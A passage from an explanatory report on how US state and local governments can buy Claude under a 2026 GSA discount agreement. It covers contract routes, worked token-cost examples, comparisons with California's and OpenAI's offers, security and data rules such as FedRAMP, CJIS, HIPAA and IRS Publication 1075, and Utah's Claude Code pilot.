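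The new contract began on 16 September 2026. By November, Carahsoft listed 12 states besides Utah that had joined, including Florida, Illinois and Pennsylvania. The City of Lincoln had signed its own agreement. Another 19 states, including California, appeared only under the older NASPO contract, which ends for them on 13 January 2027.

Carahsoft lists January 2027 as the end date for the Idaho and Arkansas contracts, but both states' purchasing websites list 15 September 2026. The states may have extended the contracts without updating their websites. Before placing an order, a city in either state should ask the state purchasing office for proof that the contract is still in force.

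Carahsoft's March announcement doesn't mention Claude, and Anthropic's October announcement doesn't mention NASPO. A government using this route needs written confirmation that Claude is on the contract and that the 40% discount applies. A contract that includes Claude doesn't necessarily include the discount, as the Texas price list shows.

Carahsoft also sells through OMNIA Partners, another purchasing cooperative, under contracts awarded by bodies such as Cobb County, Georgia. Florida and Fairfax County, Virginia, have based their own contracts on Cobb County's. The same two questions apply to all of these contracts.

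NASPO ValuePoint tells buyers that it "cannot prescribe a single buying process", because the rules differ between states and even between organisations in the same state. A city might need council approval for an order that a state agency could place through its online purchasing system. Carahsoft's *Top 7 State and Local Contract Vehicles* therefore goes too far when it promotes contracts like these as a way to buy technology "while ensuring compliance".

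### What GSA does for a non-federal buyer

GSA vets the reseller, negotiates the discount and runs a customer service centre that answers buyers' questions. The county must choose a product, follow state law, place the order and pay the bill itself.

GSA also wrote most of its guidance for federal agencies. It advises buyers to consult their Chief SI Officer, a post few counties have. GSA keeps the detailed ordering information for OneGov deals in an online community on USDA Connect, where, as with the discount sheet, a county employee may not be able to log in.

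### One county's order

A Texas county might want Claude Enterprise for 200 employees and expect to use about $60,000 worth of tokens a year at list price, or $36,000 with the discount.

The county's purchasing officer and attorney first check the law. Texas law lets the county buy through the Schedule without seeking bids, but the county may have its own rules on who must approve a $36,000 contract. If federal grants will pay for any of it, the attorney also checks the grant terms. The IT department confirms that Claude Enterprise meets the county's security rules, because a different product would need a different quote.

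The officer then contacts Carahsoft and asks for its GSA Schedule contract number and the item number for Claude Enterprise. The officer can confirm that the contract is still active in eLibrary, GSA's online directory. The officer should also check that the quote is under the Schedule contract, because Carahsoft holds the Texas state contract too. A quote under the Texas contract might come with a 2% discount.

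State law doesn't require competing bids for this order, but getting more than one quote would still be sensible. If no other reseller offers Claude on the Schedule, the county can compare it with ChatGPT. The two products may have different prices per token and use different numbers of tokens for the same job, so a fair comparison would give both the same sample of county work and compare the total cost.

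When the quote for Claude arrives, the officer checks the arithmetic. The quote should show the starting price per token, the 40% reduction and the price the county will pay. If it shows only the final price, the officer can't tell whether Carahsoft applied the discount. The quote should also list any fees the discount doesn't cover and the date the discounted price ends.

A county sends its own contract terms to Carahsoft before placing an order. These might let the county cancel if its commissioners don't fund the next year, and require the seller to cooperate with public records requests. If Carahsoft objects, the two sides can negotiate before the county has committed to buy.

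Once they agree, the county issues a purchase order. It should include the Schedule contract number, the quote number, the product name and the agreed terms. It should also set a maximum amount, such as $36,000 for the year, because a token-based order otherwise has no spending limit. Carahsoft then has five business days to reject the order.

The last step is to set up the accounts. The county appoints an administrator, who adds employees and decides what each group can use. GSA advises buyers to set usage limits and regularly review usage reports. A limit for each department would stop one office from spending the county's whole budget for Claude.

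Setup may be much quicker than the purchase. Anthropic says that in a Utah pilot with 34 software developers, 80% had Claude Code, its programming tool, working within 30 minutes. The county's legal checks and approvals are likely to take weeks.

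## What will it cost, and do other offers cost less?

A city with 200 light users and 10 software developers might pay about $3,600 a month for Claude tokens under the October agreement. Its full bill could be more than twice that if it must also pay the per-user fee Anthropic normally charges Claude Enterprise customers. Neither Anthropic nor GSA has publicly confirmed whether governments must pay this fee. OpenAI's deal with GSA has a larger discount and no user fee, so it looks cheaper. Public bodies in California have a third choice, which may suit light users better.

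### How token billing works

Anthropic charges separately for input tokens (the text Claude reads) and output tokens (the text it writes). Input includes the user's question, any attached documents and the earlier part of the conversation. With 40% off, a government pays 60% of the normal price:

cost = 0.6 × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

Anthropic sets its prices per million tokens, and they depend on the model:

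| Model | List price per million tokens (input / output) | With 40% off |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | $1 / $5 | $0.60 / $3 |
| Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $1.20 / $6 |
| Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | $3 / $15 |
| Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $4.80 / $24 |

The first three list prices are from Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which took effect on 31 August. The last is from a newer product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, so a buyer may need to check the price of the model it plans to use. The right-hand column assumes that the discount comes off these list prices, which neither Anthropic nor GSA has confirmed.

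Most single tasks cost little. Summarizing a 200-page planning file would cost about 17 cents on Sonnet 5 with the discount, or 67 cents on Fable 5.2, if the file came to 130,000 tokens and the summary to 2,000.

The way a government runs Claude also affects the price. Anthropic charges 10% more to keep all processing in the United States, which some governments may require. It charges half price for batch processing, which suits work that can wait. Opus 5 has a list price of $6 and $30 on Amazon's GovCloud, a separate cloud region for government work. Until the discount applies to purchases through cloud providers, a city using GovCloud would pay twice Anthropic's discounted price.

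### A city's monthly bill

Suppose the city's 200 light users work with Claude Sonnet 5, and each sends ten requests a day, 20 days a month. An average request has 4,000 tokens of input and gets a 500-token reply.

The ten developers use coding agents, programs in which Claude reads files, changes code and runs tests by itself. An agent sends much of the same code to the model again at each step, so its input adds up quickly. Suppose each developer's agent calls Opus 5 a hundred times a day, with 50,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output each time.

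| | Light users | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 200 | 10 |
| Input tokens per person | 0.8 million | 100 million |
| Output tokens per person | 0.1 million | 2 million |
| List price per person | $2.60 | $550 |
| Discounted price per person | $1.56 | $330 |
| Discounted total | $312 | $3,300 |

The city would pay $3,612 a month for tokens, or about $43,000 a year. The developers are fewer than 5% of the users but account for 91% of the cost. The usage amounts are assumptions, which a city could replace with figures from a short pilot.

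The total depends far more on the developers than on everyone else. If all 200 light users doubled their use, the bill would rise by $312, or 9%. If one developer left several agents running and used ten times as many tokens, it would rise by $2,970, or 82%.

Caching could greatly reduce the developers' bill. Anthropic charges less when a customer's software stores text and reuses it soon afterwards. On Opus 5, reading a million tokens from this cache costs $0.50 instead of $5, but storing them for five minutes costs $6.25. If the agents read 90% of their input from the cache and stored the other 10%, the developers' bill would fall from $3,300 to $945. The city would then pay $1,257 a month, assuming the 40% discount also covers cached tokens.

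The bill also depends on the model. Without caching, switching the developers from Opus 5 to Fable 5.2 would raise their bill by 60%, to $5,280. Caching would narrow the gap because Fable 5.2 has a lower price for cached text than Opus 5. Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding.

### Can a city predict its bill?

GSA argues that this kind of pricing "scales with actual use", Wilkinson reported. A city that buys 200 fixed-price licences pays for all of them even if half the staff never log in, whereas a city billed only for tokens would pay nothing for idle users.

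Alongside that argument, Wilkinson reported warnings from two research firms. Gartner said costs are hard to predict under consumption-based pricing because suppliers are not open enough about how they count and bill tokens. Tracy Woo, an analyst at Forrester, warned that "a small group of power users" can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

The city's bill supports both GSA's and Forrester's claims. Token billing is cheap for the light users, but the ten developers could easily push the city over budget. Gartner's warning is a little harder to assess. Anthropic publishes its token prices, but a city can't know in advance how many tokens an agent will need to fix old software. The cost of a job can also change when the city switches models, even if the price per token stays the same.

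GSA warns in its buying advice that usage costs "can grow quickly" without proper monitoring, so it recommends usage limits.

According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, a Claude Enterprise administrator can set a spending limit for the whole organisation and for each person. A city that set monthly limits of $5 for each light user and $500 for each developer would pay at most $6,000 a month for tokens.

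The drawback is that Claude stops working for anyone who reaches the limit. On plans bought through Anthropic's sales team, it stays off until the next billing period or until an administrator raises the limit. A developer could lose access halfway through an urgent repair. Administrators can see how many people are blocked and how many days of use have been lost to the limits, which should help them find limits that are too low.

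The payment method also affects the risk of overspending or losing access. Customers who sign up online buy credits in advance, and all their employees share one balance. The city can't spend more than that balance unless it buys more credits, but ten busy developers could use it up and leave the other 200 employees without Claude. Customers who buy through the sales team get a monthly bill for what they've used, so nobody loses access unexpectedly, but the bill has no limit unless the city sets one. These are Anthropic's commercial arrangements, and a reseller's may differ.

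### Does the discount cover the user fee?

Claude Enterprise customers normally pay a fee for each user, known as a seat fee, plus a charge for every token they use. The seat fee covers only access, according to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*. Some older plans included some usage in the fee, but Anthropic no longer offers them to new customers.

Anthropic's help pages don't list the access fee. Pricing guides from two software companies, Runbear (2026) and SpendHound, put it at $20 per user per month. For the city's 210 users, that would be $4,200 a month, more than it would spend on tokens. A light user would cost $20 for access and $1.56 for usage.

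The answer to the user-fee question therefore makes a big difference to the bill:

| User fee under the October agreement | Monthly fees | Total with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Waived | $0 | $3,612 |
| Reduced by 40% | $2,520 | $6,132 |
| Charged in full | $4,200 | $7,812 |

The 40% discount probably doesn't apply to the user fee. GSA promised 40% off tokens, which is more specific than Anthropic's wording, and FedScoop and Constantin both reported the discount as one on token use.

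However, there may be no fee to discount. Constantin reported that agencies "pay only for what they use", which is hard to reconcile with charging $20 a month for an employee who never opens Claude. Anthropic's promise of no minimum spend also conflicts with its usual Enterprise terms, which require at least 20 users for customers who sign up online and 50 for those who go through the sales team. At $20 per user per month, those minimums come to $4,800 and $12,000 a year before any usage.

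A waiver of the access fee is plausible but unconfirmed. The main reason for doubt is that GSA publicly ruled out an access fee for ChatGPT but not for Claude. Until the seller confirms a waiver in writing, a city should budget for the full $20. For the Texas county with 200 employees, that would add $48,000 a year to a $36,000 token bill.

When software calls Claude through the API, Anthropic charges for use, not for each employee. A government buying Claude for Government should ask whether that product has its own user fee.

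A very small government could also consider Claude Team, Anthropic's plan for groups of 2 to 150 people. Runbear lists it at $20 per user per month on an annual plan, including a usage allowance. A town would pay $100 a month for five employees, with no token charges as long as they stayed within that allowance. But Team isn't among the products in the October agreement, and it lacks some of Enterprise's security controls, such as audit logs.

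### California's 50% discount

California announced its own agreement with Anthropic on 29 June 2026, four months before GSA's. State agencies can get Claude at half price "per seat", according to *Governor Newsom announces a first-of-its-kind partnership* (California Governor's Office, 2026). Local governments in the state get the same offer.

The agreement also includes free training for staff and technical help from Anthropic. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) confirms that cities and counties get this support too. State departments can buy Claude through a central purchasing programme, which the Department of Technology says will save them time and money.

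Neither announcement gives an end date or explains how tokens will be charged. If a "seat" means the current Enterprise seat, half price saves $10 per user per month, and tokens may still cost the full list price. The Department of Technology refers more broadly to "a 50% discount" on Claude, which could include tokens. Or California may have negotiated seats that include some usage, as Anthropic's older plans did.

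A discount of 50% sounds better than one of 40%, but the two may apply to different charges. Suppose California takes half off the $20 user fee and nothing off tokens, while the October agreement takes 40% off tokens and nothing off the fee. If *u* is the list price of the tokens an average user consumes in a month, the cost per user is:

- California: $10 + *u*
- October agreement: $20 + 0.6*u*

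The two cost the same when *u* is $25. California's offer is cheaper below that, because the saving on the fee is worth more, and the October agreement is cheaper above it.

A light user in the example consumes $2.60 of tokens a month at list price, so California's offer would cost $12.60 and the October agreement $21.56. A developer consumes $550, so California's offer would cost $560 and the October agreement $350.

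For the whole city, which offer is cheaper depends on caching. Without caching, average use is about $29 per person, just above the break-even point, and the city would pay $7,812 under the October agreement and $8,120 under California's. With caching, average use falls to about $10 per person, and California's offer is cheaper by more than $1,200 a month.

The break-even point also moves if the terms are different:

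| October agreement | California agreement | Cheaper offer |
|---|---|---|
| Full user fee, 40% off tokens | 50% off fee only | California below $25 of tokens per user; October above |
| 40% off both | 50% off fee only | California below $5; October above |
| No user fee, 40% off tokens | 50% off fee only | October at any level of use |
| Full user fee, 40% off tokens | 50% off both | California at any level of use |
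| No user fee, 40% off tokens | 50% off both | October below $100; California above |

A California city might do best by using both agreements. It could buy seats for its light users through the state and run its developers' coding agents on the Claude API at GSA's 40% discount. On the terms in the first row, and without caching, that would cost $5,820 a month, about $2,000 less than putting everyone on the October agreement. Neither agreement's public description rules this out, but the city would have two contracts to manage.

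For a small city, California's free training may be worth more than the difference in price. If the two offers are within a few hundred dollars a month of each other, one useful training session could be reason enough to choose California's.

### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's agreement is easier to price because the company has confirmed that governments don't pay its usual monthly fee of $15 per user. Governments also get 50% off usage with no minimum commitment, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). The offer runs from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028, ending a month before Claude's discount.

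Waiving the fee is particularly useful for light users. The city would save $3,000 a month on its 200 light users compared with OpenAI's normal terms, before any saving on tokens. It could also give ChatGPT to staff who might use it only once a month, without paying for the time they don't use it.

OpenAI also promises usage estimates, spending controls and guidance on managing costs. These address the problem Gartner and Forrester raised, but a city would still have to set its own limits.

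Governments can get half off Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's service for cybersecurity teams. They pay the standard price for Daybreak Red, which offers more advanced security work such as testing whether a flaw can be exploited.

A larger discount doesn't necessarily mean a smaller bill. Bot Mutiny notes that GSA's public documents don't give a price per token for ChatGPT or identify the list price to which the 50% discount applies. To compare costs, a buyer would need both companies' prices and the number of tokens each product uses for the same work.

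A job that costs $100 in ChatGPT tokens at list price would cost $50 after the 50% discount. With Claude's 40% discount and no user fee, Claude would be cheaper only if its tokens for the same job cost less than $83 at list price. If Claude has a $20 monthly user fee, a light user who consumed $2.60 of tokens a month at list price on either product would cost $21.56 on Claude and $1.30 on ChatGPT.

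Claude could still be the better buy for the developers. When a city is spending $330 a month per developer, a $20 fee matters much less than whether the agent finishes the job the first time. After trying both, a city could reasonably choose ChatGPT for most staff and Claude for developers, or the reverse.

### Who can choose among all three?

Only public bodies in California can choose among all three offers. State agencies, cities and counties there can use the state's agreement with Anthropic, and GSA lists both of its own offers as open to state and local governments. Buyers still need a lawful way to place the order.

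California school districts and public universities may have the same choice, but the state's announcements name only state agencies and local governments "including cities and counties". The announcements don't mention tribal governments in California, which can use both GSA offers.

State and local governments outside California can use the two GSA offers or try to negotiate their own terms. California's agreement may help them negotiate. A large state, for example, could cite it when asking Anthropic for half-price seats or free training, although Anthropic might reply that it gave its home state special terms.

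### The $1 billion estimate

Anthropic's announcement includes an estimate that the discounts will save "the government" $1 billion. If those savings come from a 40% discount on list prices, governments would use $2.5 billion worth of Claude at list price and pay $1.5 billion for it, or about $56 million a month over the agreement's 27 months.

The estimate of $56 million a month is possible only if governments use coding agents heavily or run Claude in large automated systems. GSA said in September that its OneGov AI agreements had given about 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. If all of them used Claude, $56 million a month would be about $16 each, or ten times what a light user in the example spends on tokens. The same amount would pay for about 168,000 developers at $330 a month.

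Anthropic's announcement doesn't say who made the estimate or how. It also leaves out the period it covers, the expected amount of use, the price used for comparison, and whether "the government" includes states and cities. If they are included, the spending could come from many more employees than the 3.5 million at federal agencies.

Whether the agreement saves money depends mostly on the price it is compared with. Federal agencies had been getting Claude for a nominal $1, so most of them will pay more under the new agreement and save only relative to a list price they weren't paying. Some of the expected use probably also depends on the discount. If a city buys $10,000 worth of tokens for $6,000 but would have bought none at full price, the discount has increased its spending by $6,000, though the purchase may still be worthwhile.

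GSA's savings figures are also hard to check. In September it credited its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion of savings but did not explain the calculation in its announcement. Anthropic's savings estimate for a single agreement is more than two-thirds of that total.

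## Which Claude products meet state and local security and data rules?

Claude Enterprise is enough for most ordinary office work. For police records and federal tax data, agencies generally need Claude for Government or Claude inside an approved cloud environment. All of these are available to state and local agencies. No Claude product makes an agency compliant by itself, because the rules also cover the agency's contracts, staff and records.

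### FedRAMP status of each product

FedRAMP has three main security levels, Low, Moderate and High, based on how much harm a breach could do. High is for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, such as those used by police and emergency services. FedRAMP authorises cloud services rather than AI models, so the same Claude model can run in one product that has authorisation and another that doesn't.

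The table shows where each product stood in late November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the company's page for public-sector buyers.

| Product | FedRAMP level | How staff use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude for Government | High | Desktop app only |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | High in GovCloud, Moderate in Amazon's US East and West regions | Through the agency's own software |
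| Claude through Google Vertex AI | High, with Google's Assured Workloads controls | Through the agency's own software |
| Claude Enterprise | None yet; in process for Moderate | Browser, desktop or phone |
| Claude API bought from Anthropic | None | Through the agency's own software |

Claude Enterprise had made no visible progress toward authorisation since the October announcement, and Anthropic had no confirmed date for it. The company is using FedRAMP 20x, a faster process that GSA announced in March 2025 and that relies more on automated checks. OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Enterprise has already reached FedRAMP Moderate through this process. A state that insists on Moderate could therefore buy OpenAI's standard business product, but it would have to get Claude through Claude for Government or a cloud provider.

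Claude for Government has been generally available since 30 September. Anthropic offers it to federal, state and local agencies, to contractors that support government work, and to other "qualifying public sector organizations". These presumably include tribal and territorial governments, which Anthropic doesn't name. Anthropic confirms that Carahsoft can sell Claude through NASPO ValuePoint and OMNIA Partners, but doesn't specify which Claude products those contracts include.

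Claude for Government runs on systems operated by Palantir, a data-analysis company. It has no listing of its own on FedRAMP's public marketplace, so officials who want to verify the authorisation there have to look under "Palantir Federal Cloud Service – Supporting Services".

The main drawback is that it has no browser or mobile version, so a building inspector who works from a phone couldn't use it on site.

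For now, Claude for Government is also the only product that clearly combines FedRAMP authorisation with the 40% discount, because Anthropic has promised to extend the discount to Bedrock and Vertex AI only later. GSA's ordering page lists only Claude Enterprise, which Anthropic discourages agencies from using for police data.

### Rules that bind states and cities

Congress and federal agencies set up FedRAMP for federal use. A state or city has to follow it only if its own law, a contract or the rules attached to its data require it. But GSA tells buyers on its ordering page that cloud providers must have FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting it. Claude Enterprise is in the process, so it meets that requirement.

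Which rules apply usually depends more on the kind of data than on the kind of government. An AI system is subject to every legal duty attached to the data it processes, according to *AI Compliance Requirements for State and Local Government*, a guide from the data-security company Kiteworks.

| Rule | Data it protects | What Anthropic's government page offers |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's CJIS Security Policy | Criminal justice information, such as fingerprints and criminal histories | Points to Claude for Government, Bedrock in GovCloud, or Vertex AI with Assured Workloads |
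| HIPAA | Patient information held by health providers, health plans and their suppliers | A HIPAA-ready setup and a signed agreement for Enterprise and API customers |
| IRS Publication 1075 | Federal tax information that an agency receives from the IRS | The same products as for CJIS |
| FERPA and state student privacy laws | Student records | No specific guidance |
| GovRAMP, where a state requires it | Data in a state or local government's cloud services | No specific guidance |

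**Student records.** FERPA, the federal student privacy law, lets a school share records with a supplier that does work the school's staff would otherwise do. The school must keep direct control over how the supplier uses the records. Many states have stricter laws, and some require a written data agreement. A school district should have those terms in its contract before teachers enter names or grades into Claude.

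**GovRAMP**, a nonprofit called StateRAMP until 2025, checks cloud services for state and local governments against standards similar to FedRAMP's. Each government decides whether to require this check. A city in a state that requires it should look for the exact Claude product on GovRAMP's public list. If the product isn't there, the city can ask whether the state accepts FedRAMP authorisation instead. That would help a city buying Claude for Government, but not one buying Claude Enterprise.

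Texas has its own certification programme, TX-RAMP. The Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) lists Claude Enterprise and the Claude API as certified at Level 2, the higher of the programme's two levels, from 9 April 2026 to 8 April 2029. Texas state agencies can therefore use both products, even though neither has FedRAMP authorisation. The certification doesn't override FBI or IRS rules, so it wouldn't be enough for a Texas police department to use either product with criminal records.

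### A parks department drafting letters

Claude Enterprise should suit a parks department that uses Claude to answer questions about picnic permits and closed trails, because that work involves little sensitive data. Anthropic recommends the product for government work that doesn't require FedRAMP. In an older help page, Anthropic called it appropriate for "the majority of State and Local government uses".

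The department still has to check whether its state or city has a security standard for all cloud services. It should also tell staff what information to keep out of Claude, since even a parks department may hold payment details or medical forms for children at its summer camp.

A small department might choose Claude for Government, the more secure product, because of its price. Anthropic sells it as prepaid usage, without Claude Enterprise's usual user fee or 20-user minimum. A department with eight employees could find it cheaper than Claude Enterprise, depending on the size of the prepaid blocks, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

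### A police records unit

A police records unit might want Claude to summarise incident reports or mark passages the department must remove before releasing them. Some of those reports contain criminal histories from FBI databases. According to Microsoft's guidance for its cloud customers, *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS)*, police agencies must ensure that any cloud service that stores, processes or transmits such data complies with the FBI's policy.

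Claude for Government is the best fit if employees will work with Claude directly. If the unit's records software will call Claude, the unit needs Bedrock in GovCloud or Vertex AI with Assured Workloads. On Bedrock, the unit should also check that the model it plans to use is authorised, because Amazon gets each one authorised separately.

Anthropic says that agencies with criminal justice data typically use these products "inside an environment their security team has approved". Getting that approval could take most of the effort. The FBI doesn't certify cloud products as CJIS-compliant, and its policy has requirements that FedRAMP High doesn't cover. For example, people who can see the data unencrypted generally need fingerprint-based background checks, and a contractor's staff may have to sign a security addendum.

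Anthropic's government page doesn't mention background checks or the addendum. The unit should ask who at Anthropic and Palantir could see its data and whether those people meet the FBI's requirements.

Vertex AI may make this easier. Google Cloud offers contractual commitments to criminal justice customers and describes controls that include personnel screening. Those commitments cover only Google's part of the system, so the unit would still need approval from its state's CJIS authority, often the state police. In the meantime, the unit could test Claude on invented reports.

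### A benefits agency with health and tax data

A state agency that handles Medicaid and food assistance has a harder choice because one applicant's file could contain medical records, a tax return the applicant supplied, and income data from the IRS.

Medicaid is a health plan under HIPAA, so any supplier that handles its patient data must sign a business associate agreement, a contract on how it will protect that data. Anthropic offers one to Claude Enterprise and API customers. HIPAA doesn't require FedRAMP authorisation, so Claude Enterprise could work for Medicaid patient data.

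IRS Publication 1075 requires FedRAMP authorisation for cloud services that hold data from the IRS, which rules out Claude Enterprise for now. The publication doesn't cover the tax return that the applicant supplied, because that didn't come from the IRS.

Claude for Government has the authorisation, but Anthropic's government page lists the HIPAA agreement only for Enterprise and the API. Unless Anthropic will also sign one for Claude for Government, none of these products is suitable for the whole file.

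A benefits agency that handles health and tax data might be able to use Claude through Amazon Bedrock in GovCloud or Google's Vertex AI with Assured Workloads. Both offer Claude at FedRAMP High, and Amazon and Google sign HIPAA agreements for many of their cloud services. The agency would have to confirm that its HIPAA agreement covers Claude and notify the IRS at least 45 days before moving tax data into the cloud. It would also need legal advice, because federal tax law limits the tax data that benefits agencies can share with contractors.

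The simplest option may be for the agency to keep IRS data out of Claude and use Claude Enterprise, with a signed HIPAA agreement, for the rest of the file. That works only if staff can reliably separate the IRS data from the rest, which is difficult when a caseworker has copied an IRS income figure into the case notes.

### Training, retention and public records

According to the service description that accompanies the Texas certificate, Anthropic does not train its models on Claude Enterprise customers' data. It also doesn't train on API prompts and outputs "by default", so an API customer may be able to allow it. The Texas Department of Information Resources provides the description only as a companion to the certificate, so Texas may not have tested those claims. Anthropic's government page doesn't discuss training on Claude for Government data. Whichever product a city chooses, it should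 get a ban on training written into its contract.

The products also store conversations differently. Claude Enterprise customers can choose how long to keep their data. With Claude for Government, conversation history stays on the employee's work computer, according to Anthropic's *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026). Claude still processes each request inside the FedRAMP High environment.

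Local storage helps protect confidentiality but makes public records harder to manage. State public-records laws generally cover what employees write for work, in any format. A prompt asking Claude to draft a reply to a resident's complaint and Claude's answer could well both be public records. The state's retention rules determine how long the city must keep them, and the city may be able to withhold confidential details.

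A city using Claude Enterprise has audit logs and a Compliance API, which lets its own software retrieve records of what employees did in Claude. Claude for Government has an audit log that Anthropic describes as a log of administrative actions, and its usage exports contain only metering data. A city using it may therefore have to collect conversations from individual laptops, and could lose them if it wipes a laptop when an employee leaves. The city should arrange to back up these conversations before staff start using the product.

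HIPAA customers may have the opposite problem, because Anthropic may store none of their prompts or answers. Anthropic's older help page says the HIPAA agreement requires this "zero data retention" and excludes web search. The newer government page doesn't repeat either condition. If zero data retention still applies, a health department would need its own system for saving any conversations it must legally keep.

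### Do GSA's AI contract terms protect a city?

GSA has written a standard contract clause to protect government data in AI systems, but the clause may not cover a city's Claude order.

GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), contained strong protections. It banned suppliers from training AI models on government data. It required them to delete the data when the contract ended and to let the government export it in formats that other systems could read.

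GSA revised the draft and released the final clause in the autumn. It overrides conflicting commercial terms and gives the contractor 72 hours to report a material violation, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The contractor must also pass the requirements on to subcontractors that develop or run the AI, which should include Anthropic if Carahsoft held the contract. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that cloud hosts and support firms can access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract.

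It is unclear whether the clause is in the contract through which Carahsoft sells Claude. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to the Schedule in an update on 6 November. But companies normally have to sign such updates, so Carahsoft's contract may not have changed on that date. Will reported that the contracting officer can decide whether to add the clause to existing contracts. Neither GSA nor Anthropic has said publicly whether the Claude agreement includes it.

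It is also unclear whether the clause protects non-federal buyers. In the March draft, GSA defined "Government" as any body authorised to buy through it under two sections of federal law. One of those sections created cooperative purchasing, so the draft appears to have included states and cities. Wiley's list of notable changes in the final definitions doesn't include "Government". This suggests the final clause still covers cities, but the evidence is weak because Wiley compared the final text with a draft later than March's.

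Even if the clause applies, a city may need more protection than it provides. The contractor has to report violations to the contracting officer, who could be a GSA official with no duty to tell the city. The March draft also let the buyer and seller change many of the data terms for an individual order. A city should therefore read the reseller's terms closely, even if the quote cites a Schedule contract that contains the clause.

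The clause wouldn't automatically apply if the city bought directly from Anthropic or through a state contract that didn't include it. However the city buys Claude, the safest approach is to put the protections in its own order. The order should ban training on the city's data, set a deadline for reporting breaches to the city, and require that the data be deleted when the contract ends. It should also require the seller to help the city retrieve conversations for public-records requests, which a clause written mainly for federal agencies may not cover.

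## Which state and local governments use Claude, and with what results?

Utah, California, Maryland and the District of Columbia's health department all started using Claude before the October agreement. Texas has joined an Anthropic security programme that comes with free credits. Only Utah has published figures on what its staff gained. No state or local order under the October agreement was publicly known by 5 December 2026.

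| Government | Known use | In use by | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Chatbot about a food benefit | June 2025 | Fewer calls, no figure given |
| D.C. Department of Health | A service for the public | August 2025 | None |
| California | Customer service, Medicaid work, cyber defence, public consultation | September 2025 | None |
| Utah | Programming | Early 2026 | Developers' estimates of hours saved |
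| Texas | Cyber defence | June 2026 | None |

### What do the national totals measure?

Anthropic said in its October announcement that about 500 federal, state and local government organisations use Claude. It didn't say how many of them are state or local.

Anthropic also didn't define "organisation" or "use". Utah's pilot involved 10 agencies, which could count as ten organisations or one. A city whose security team has tried some free credits might count the same as a department with thousands of paid accounts. Even if all 500 were local governments, they would be less than 1% of the roughly 90,000 in the country.

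Anthropic published the figure on the day it announced the discount, so the discount can't have caused the use that the figure describes. The figure could therefore serve as a baseline. If Anthropic publishes a new total in 2027 using the same method, the difference would show how many organisations have started using Claude since, though still not how many are states or cities.

The announcement also includes two growth figures, but neither measures state and local adoption. Weekly active users of Claude for Government rose about eightfold between February and October. State and local agencies can buy that product, but so can federal agencies and contractors, and Anthropic didn't give a starting number or break down the users by type of customer. The figure also excludes Claude Enterprise, which a parks department or school district would be more likely to use.

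The other figure, a 20-fold rise in "usage" in a year, covers only federal civilian agencies. "Usage" may measure tokens rather than users. In the earlier example of a city's bill, one developer with coding agents used more than 100 times as many tokens as a light user, so a few programming teams could account for much of the rise.

### Utah's programming pilot

In early 2026, Utah's Division of Technology Services gave Claude Code to 34 developers in 10 executive-branch agencies for four weeks. *How Claude Code could help reshape Utah government*, an interview Anthropic sponsored on the news site Axios, gives the fullest account. In it, the state's chief information officer, Alan Fuller, and AI director, Christian Napier, describe the trial. The statements are the officials' own, but Anthropic paid for the space and had an interest in a flattering account.

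Utah surveyed the developers right after the launch and again at the end:

| Survey | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Working setup within 30 minutes | 80% |
| Start | A "magic moment", or early success, within an hour | 77% |
| End | Claude Code saved at least 20 hours over the four weeks | 71% |
| End | Claude Code saved more than 40 hours | About 29% |

Utah got the hours by asking developers how much time they thought Claude Code had saved. Neither official mentioned timing any work, checking the estimates against project records, or using a comparison group, such as similar developers who did similar work without the tool. Without a comparison group, it is hard to know how long the work would otherwise have taken.

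Fuller and Napier didn't explain how Utah chose the 34 developers or how many of them answered the surveys. If all 34 answered the final survey, 24 reported saving at least 20 hours and 10 reported saving more than 40. The percentages from the first survey don't quite fit 34 people but fit 30, so four developers may have skipped it, or Napier may have been rounding.

Napier also cited a "25% time-reclaimed metric", which is easy to misread. The median developer reported saving between 20 and 40 hours, or 12.5% to 25% of four 40-hour weeks. Only 29% of the developers said they saved more than 40 hours, and they would have had to save at least 60 hours each for the average to be 25%.

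An earlier report has the same problem. Napier told a conference of state technology chiefs that 30% of the developers in the pilot had saved more than 40 hours. The summary line of *An AI ‘Magic Moment’ Accelerates IT Development in Utah*, published by the government technology news site GovTech, left out the 30% and credited the pilot with "saving 40 hours of work". GovTech also put the number of agencies at 11, not 10.

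Whether savings like these justify the cost depends on how accurate the developers' estimates are. In the earlier city example, Claude access costs $330 a month per developer with the discount. If Claude Code saved each developer 20 hours a month, the city would pay $16.50 for every hour saved, far less than a programmer's wage. If the developers had overestimated fourfold and saved only five hours, the city would pay $66 an hour, and it would be much less clear that the purchase was worthwhile. A state considering a large purchase therefore has good reason to time some of the work.

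It should also count the bugs. Napier warned at the conference that it is easy to use such tools irresponsibly and "build really buggy solutions", and said Utah needed standards to prevent this. Neither account includes an error count, and four weeks is too short to learn whether quickly written code is expensive to maintain.

Fuller said that even some of Utah's own AI team had been sceptical of coding agents at first. By the end of the pilot, almost nine in ten of the engineers saw their role shifting from carrying out work to directing it. They also reported more satisfaction and more confidence with complex projects. Napier took this as some reassurance for staff who feared for their jobs or skills, though the developers' feelings after a month don't show how many of them Utah will need in five years.

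Utah's technology leaders now recommend Claude Code for the state's software developers generally. Neither they nor Anthropic has announced a purchase.

### Three cases from unnamed states

Anthropic's October announcement includes three more examples from state governments but doesn't name the states. The examples may all come from the same state, and one may come from Utah. Constantin's coverage the next day repeated several of Anthropic's adoption figures without independent confirmation.

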